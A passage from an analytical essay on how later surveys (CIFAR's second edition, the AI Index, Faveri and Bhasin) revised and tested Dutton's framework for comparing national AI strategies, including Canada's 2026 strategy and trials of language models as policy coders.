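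He also criticised the indexes that rank countries on AI. The one published by Oxford Insights, a consultancy that had helped to write Mexico's white paper, had ten equally weighted indicators, so having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use. This rewarded governments for publishing a strategy, whatever was in it. Dutton also counted strategies, but he avoided this problem by not ranking countries.

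The newest criticism is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. It mainly criticises the idea of a zero-sum contest between the United States and China, which the contributors worry could become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who led the project and was once DeepMind's head of policy, accepts that countries will compete over AI but argues that nobody knows where the finish line is, so the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

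Harding recommends the space race as a better analogy, because its rivalry led to diplomacy and international rules. The 2025 American plan also invokes the space race, but as a contest the country won (passage reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Scott doubts that the comparison works for either purpose, because the space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the moon, whereas AI development is continuous and has no obvious end.

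This criticism only partly applies to Dutton. He described a race among many countries, and he treated Denmark and Taiwan the same way as China. He never called for secrecy or for holding other countries back. But he did not say what winning would mean or how anyone would know who had won, and he described the strategies well without that idea.

The case against describing AI development as a race is stronger than the case against national strategies. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the arms race metaphor harms countries other than the two great powers, because it reduces their interests to choosing a side. Yet she wants their governments to plan more, by identifying where they depend on foreign suppliers, using public purchasing to support domestic firms and enforcing competition law.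 She criticises the British government for choosing AI as a growth sector while signalling a retreat from enforcement against the dominant technology companies. Coyle complains that British policy lacks coordination, and Dutton made the same complaint about the United States.

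## How later surveys changed the method and tested the findings

### CIFAR's second edition

CIFAR published a second edition of *Building an AI World* in May 2020, covering strategies up to the end of January. Johnny Kung was the lead author, and Dutton is not among the named contributors. CIFAR offered it to policymakers as a reference and "a toolkit of potential measures". Like Dutton, Kung did not evaluate the strategies. He left it to later research to determine whether governments had carried them out.

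Kung found 28 published strategies, 16 of them new since the first edition, and another 18 in development. Dutton had grouped the United States and Russia together as countries with AI policies but no strategy, but both published one during 2019. Eight of the 16 new strategies had no stated funding, and Malta's had money for only a few measures.

Kung kept Dutton's eight policy areas but scored them differently. Dutton had judged how much emphasis a strategy gave each area relative to the others. Kung scored each area from 0 to 5 for specificity, which measures how concrete the government's plans are.

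| Score | What the strategy contains on the policy area |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Specific measures, perhaps with funding |
| 2 or 3 | Broad goals without specific measures, or a plan to develop measures later |
| 1 | Recognition that the area matters, but no concrete goals or measures |
| 0 | No mention |

Specific measures in this sense include Germany's plan for at least 100 new AI professorships and Denmark's plan to open five public datasets to businesses and researchers.

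On the new scale, a 4 means roughly the same thing for every country, so readers can compare cells down a column of the heat map as well as along a row. The scale also avoids a problem with rankings, which always put some area last, however much a government cares about it.

Kung did not explain what separates a 4 from a 5 or a 2 from a 3, and he did not report whether a second person checked the scores. The scale also measures detail rather than size, so a government that describes a small scheme precisely can score higher than one with much larger but vaguer plans.

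Across the 28 strategies, governments were most specific about data and digital infrastructure, talent and industrial policy, and least specific about AI in government and inclusion. Research was not in the top three, although it had been a top-three priority in 16 of Dutton's 18 strategies. In all the new strategies, governments acknowledged that research matters, but many preferred to develop technology or work with foreign partners rather than concentrate on basic research at home. Luxembourg, for example, wanted to become a "living laboratory" for AI in fields such as finance and health care.

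### Three clusters

Kung then grouped the strategies by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar items. The method treats each strategy as a list of eight scores, one for each area. The distance between two strategies is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their scores. For example, two strategies that differ by one point in four areas and match in the other four are a distance of 2 apart.

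The procedure starts with 28 groups of one and joins the two closest groups again and again until only one is left. In the version Kung used, the distance between two groups is the distance between their least similar members. The result is a tree, and the analyst decides where to cut it. Kung described three clusters:

- strategies focused on research and development, which here means research, talent and industrial policy
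- strategies that are comprehensive but less specific
- strategies that are comprehensive and specific

Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are all in the research and development cluster. Dutton had spread these five across three of his four types.

The clusters are less sensitive to priorities than Dutton's types because Kung used the raw scores. A strategy with a 4 in every area and one with a 2 in every area have the same priorities, yet they are 5.7 apart. If two strategies match in six areas, but one has a 4 for research and a 2 for industry and the other has the reverse, they have opposite priorities in those two areas but are only 2.8 apart. As these distances would suggest, two of the three clusters differ mainly in how specific the strategies are.

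Kung concluded that newer strategies were more comprehensive than older ones. He suggested that the European Union may have prompted this in Europe, since its own plan was comprehensive and encouraged member states to have strategies in place by mid-2019. His list supports this idea, as 11 of the 16 new strategies came from the EU or its members. But the trend is also partly due to how he sorted the strategies. The German and EU documents in Dutton's report already covered all eight areas, and Kung counted both governments' later plans as new, which made the older group look narrower.

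### What counts as a strategy

Kung's main change was to exclude interim reports and consultation drafts. He dropped six of Dutton's original 18 governments, including Germany and the EU. By 2020, the EU, Finland and Germany had finished their plans, but Italy had not. For Denmark, Dutton had counted a wider digital strategy worth roughly DKK 950 million up to 2025, while Kung counted the AI strategy of March 2019, which had DKK 60 million. Kung does not seem to have applied his rule evenly, because he kept Mexico, which in 2018 had only an unfunded white paper.

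*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, part of Stanford University's annual series of data on AI, defines a strategy differently, as a policy document that states the aim of supporting AI's development while maximising its benefits for society. This excludes innovation and digital strategies that do not focus mainly on AI. The report lists 13 strategies from 2017 and 2018, all from governments on Dutton's list of 18. It has no entry from those years for the other five, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Singapore and South Korea. It dates Singapore's strategy to 2019 and treats the S$150 million programme of 2017, which Dutton had counted, as separate.

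The counts differ more for later years. The AI Index gives a total of more than 30 countries and regions besides Canada by the end of 2020, and it names 32 in all. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) gives 49 countries for the same date.

| Survey | Cut-off | Published strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Dutton | November 2018 | 18 |
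| Kung | January 2020 | 28 |
| *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* | December 2020 | 32 |
| Faveri and Bhasin | End of 2020 | 49 |
| Faveri and Bhasin | End of 2022 | 68 |
| Faveri and Bhasin | End of 2025 | 95 |

Faveri and Bhasin count any document that is strictly about AI and covers a whole country. Their definition is looser than the AI Index's because they don't require a stated aim of benefiting society. But both surveys leave out digital strategies, and the difference in definition alone probably does not explain a gap of 17 or more between their totals. Faveri and Bhasin also searched more thoroughly, checking 205 states and territories one by one. The AI Index described its list as an overview of "select" strategies, and it omits Denmark's 2019 strategy. Faveri and Bhasin's total of 95 is itself slightly uncertain, because their appendix names only 93 countries.

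Leaving aside Germany and the EU, Dutton described ten countries as still developing a strategy. According to Faveri and Bhasin's list, eight of them had published one by the end of 2025, and the other two, New Zealand and Tunisia, were still in progress.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a much larger database, OECD.AI, in February 2020. According to Faveri and Bhasin, it covers more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions. An initiative can be a single programme, so these figures are not counts of strategies. Azin and Zandhessami (2025) used the database in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* and put the number of countries with strategies at "over 60" by 2025, about a third fewer than Faveri and Bhasin found.

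### Have strategies become more alike?

Dutton found in 2018 that nearly every strategy was unique. Faveri and Bhasin looked for signs that strategies were becoming more alike over time, and reported a great deal of convergence.

They began by looking for recurring goals, approaches and principles in the strategies, which they turned into a list of codes. Some codes are broad, such as support for national AI research, and others are specific, such as research collaboration. They then read each strategy again, copied the passages that matched a code, and marked every code as present (1) or absent (0). Finally, they added up the marks by year of publication.

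They coded 74 national strategies. These are documents rather than countries, since an updated strategy counts again. The totals for some of the main codes are:

| Code | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Diversity and inclusion as a principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Fewer than 30 |
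| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Some of the agreement comes from the breadth of the codes. Faveri and Bhasin counted new university courses and training grants in Spain's 2024 strategy as support for research, although Dutton would have put them under talent. Their code for ethical AI use includes ten specific codes, such as privacy, transparency and safety, and a national strategy written in the 2020s could hardly avoid mentioning at least one of them.

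The evidence for change over time is weaker than the evidence for overlap. Faveri and Bhasin plotted the number of strategies with each code in each year rather than the percentage. Of the 74 documents, 18 date from 2019 and only 5 from 2018, so a code's count can rise simply because more governments published that year. They acknowledge this but argue that percentages would also mislead because some years have so few strategies. They report no check of whether two people coding the same document would agree. They also left out strategies not available in English, so Taiwan (one of Dutton's 18) and much of Latin America are missing.

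Faveri and Bhasin's results are compatible with Dutton's because they recorded whether a policy was present, while Dutton judged its relative emphasis. If one government spent 80 per cent of its AI budget on research and 20 per cent on ethics, and another did the opposite, Faveri and Bhasin would mark both policies as present in both strategies and find no difference. Dutton would find that the two governments had opposite priorities.

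Neither Kung nor Faveri and Bhasin applied the emphasis score to later documents, so their surveys don't show whether governments' priorities, as opposed to their lists of topics, have become more similar.

Inclusion does poorly under all three methods. It was the lowest priority in Dutton's ranking, and fewer than half of Faveri and Bhasin's documents contain it as a principle. In Kung's edition it was one of the two areas with the least specific plans, and Kung observed that many governments recognised equity and inclusion as important but few had very specific measures for them. The surveys cover many of the same strategies, so their results are not fully independent. Faveri and Bhasin's code is also narrower than CIFAR's policy area, which includes inclusive economic growth. Still, the methods differ enough that their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

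AI in government was also near the bottom in Kung's edition, but Faveri and Bhasin describe public-sector adoption as a widely shared approach. Many governments apparently want to use AI in public services but lack detailed plans for it.

Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with three regional ones, including the Nordic-Baltic ministers' declaration, which Dutton had listed in his essay but dropped from the CIFAR report. They concluded that the declaration is more a statement of values than a framework for action, which is a good reason to leave it out.

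### Canada's 2026 strategy and the eight areas

Canada's new strategy, AI for All, is a good test of whether the eight policy areas still fit, because Dutton found the country's 2017 plan so narrow. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) includes material on all eight.

The government still funds research institutes and wants to admit skilled AI workers faster. It also plans free AI training for everyone, a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products, a C$100 million programme to link health data, and faster purchasing of AI for the public service. On inclusion, it promises to support Indigenous-led AI projects and promote a standard for accessible AI. Its main aim is now adoption, with a target of raising the share of Canadian businesses that use AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. Dutton would probably have moved Canada from his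 research and talent type to the comprehensive one.

Computing power is harder to classify. The Canadian government plans a public supercomputer and C$700 million in affordable computing for smaller companies, on top of more than C$2 billion in existing investments. It is also finalising partnerships for large data centres, with a proposed capacity of 850 megawatts by 2030. The nearest heading is data and digital infrastructure, but CIFAR defined that as open data, test environments and regulatory sandboxes. If all the computing money were counted there, Canada's cell in a heat map would be very dark, but readers would learn almost nothing about its policy on data.

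Sovereignty is a bigger problem for the scheme because it concerns who controls a system rather than what the system is for. The Government of Canada worries that Canadian researchers and companies depend on foreign cloud platforms, which a foreign government could restrict or withdraw. It aims to build key systems at home where possible, and otherwise to work with trusted allies or buy commercial ones. A government that rented its computing from an American company could get the same score under the eight headings as one that built its own.

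None of the eight headings covers alliances. In February 2026 Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, whose members are to use common AI models, share infrastructure and agree on how to evaluate AI systems. The Canadian government also counts 11 recent partnerships with other countries that include cooperation on AI. The headings also have no natural place for the C$50 million that Canada is giving its AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and test AI models.

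Like Canada, most major economies have updated their strategies or are doing so, according to Faveri and Bhasin, and the new versions give more weight to computing power, sovereign data and safety. They suggest adding these topics to future lists of codes, since their own list does not cover them well either. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists dimensions close to CIFAR's but also has headings for security and defence and for international collaboration. Adding those two headings would fix part of the problem, but sovereignty would need a separate score for each area.

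### Dutton's influence

CIFAR's second edition shows Dutton's influence most clearly. Kung refers to the first edition throughout and keeps its eight areas, its focus on coordinated strategies and its distinction between funded and unfunded strategies.

Among surveys from outside CIFAR, similarities to Dutton's work are easier to find than citations of it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* excludes Brazil's E-Digital strategy because it does not focus on AI, and Dutton had given the same example and the same reason. The report also calls China's plan one of the most comprehensive in the world, much as he had. But it names government websites, OECD.AI and news coverage as the sources for its list. Brazil's strategy is an obvious example of a digital plan that includes AI, so two researchers could easily have chosen it independently.

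Faveri and Bhasin cite CIFAR's page on the Canadian strategy but neither of Dutton's surveys. They built their codes from the strategies and still arrived at categories similar to his: research, skills, business investment, public-sector use, ethics and infrastructure. This suggests that Dutton's headings describe the documents well. It also means that similar headings in a later survey are poor evidence that its authors had read him.

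### Surveys with language models

Researchers have begun to use language models for parts of this work. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on an international survey of science and innovation policy. The model filled in the survey using web pages about 845 initiatives in six countries, and its answers were compared with those of human experts. It gave at least one of the same answers as the experts on target groups for 95 per cent of initiatives, on policy instruments for 85 per cent and on themes for 84 per cent.

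This test is lenient because one match is enough. The model also assigned 2,336 policy instrument labels, compared with the experts' 1,281, which made a match more likely. When the model described an initiative's objectives in its own words, its description did not overlap with the experts' in about 36 per cent of cases.

Scoring is closer to what Kung did, and the models in one test did it less well. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models rate the similarity of AI safety documents on a scale from 0 to 5. Three human experts also rated two pairs of documents. The models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average, while the experts' scores were mostly close to one another. On Kung's scale, an error of that size could mean scoring a broad goal as a specific measure.

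Topic modelling, an older approach, groups passages by the words or meanings they share. In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues used it on eight EU documents and found that about 14 per cent of the groups were too incoherent to interpret. They also mention an earlier project that clustered 12 national AI strategies in a similar way.

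GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better on all these tasks, but they would still need a written rule for what each score means.
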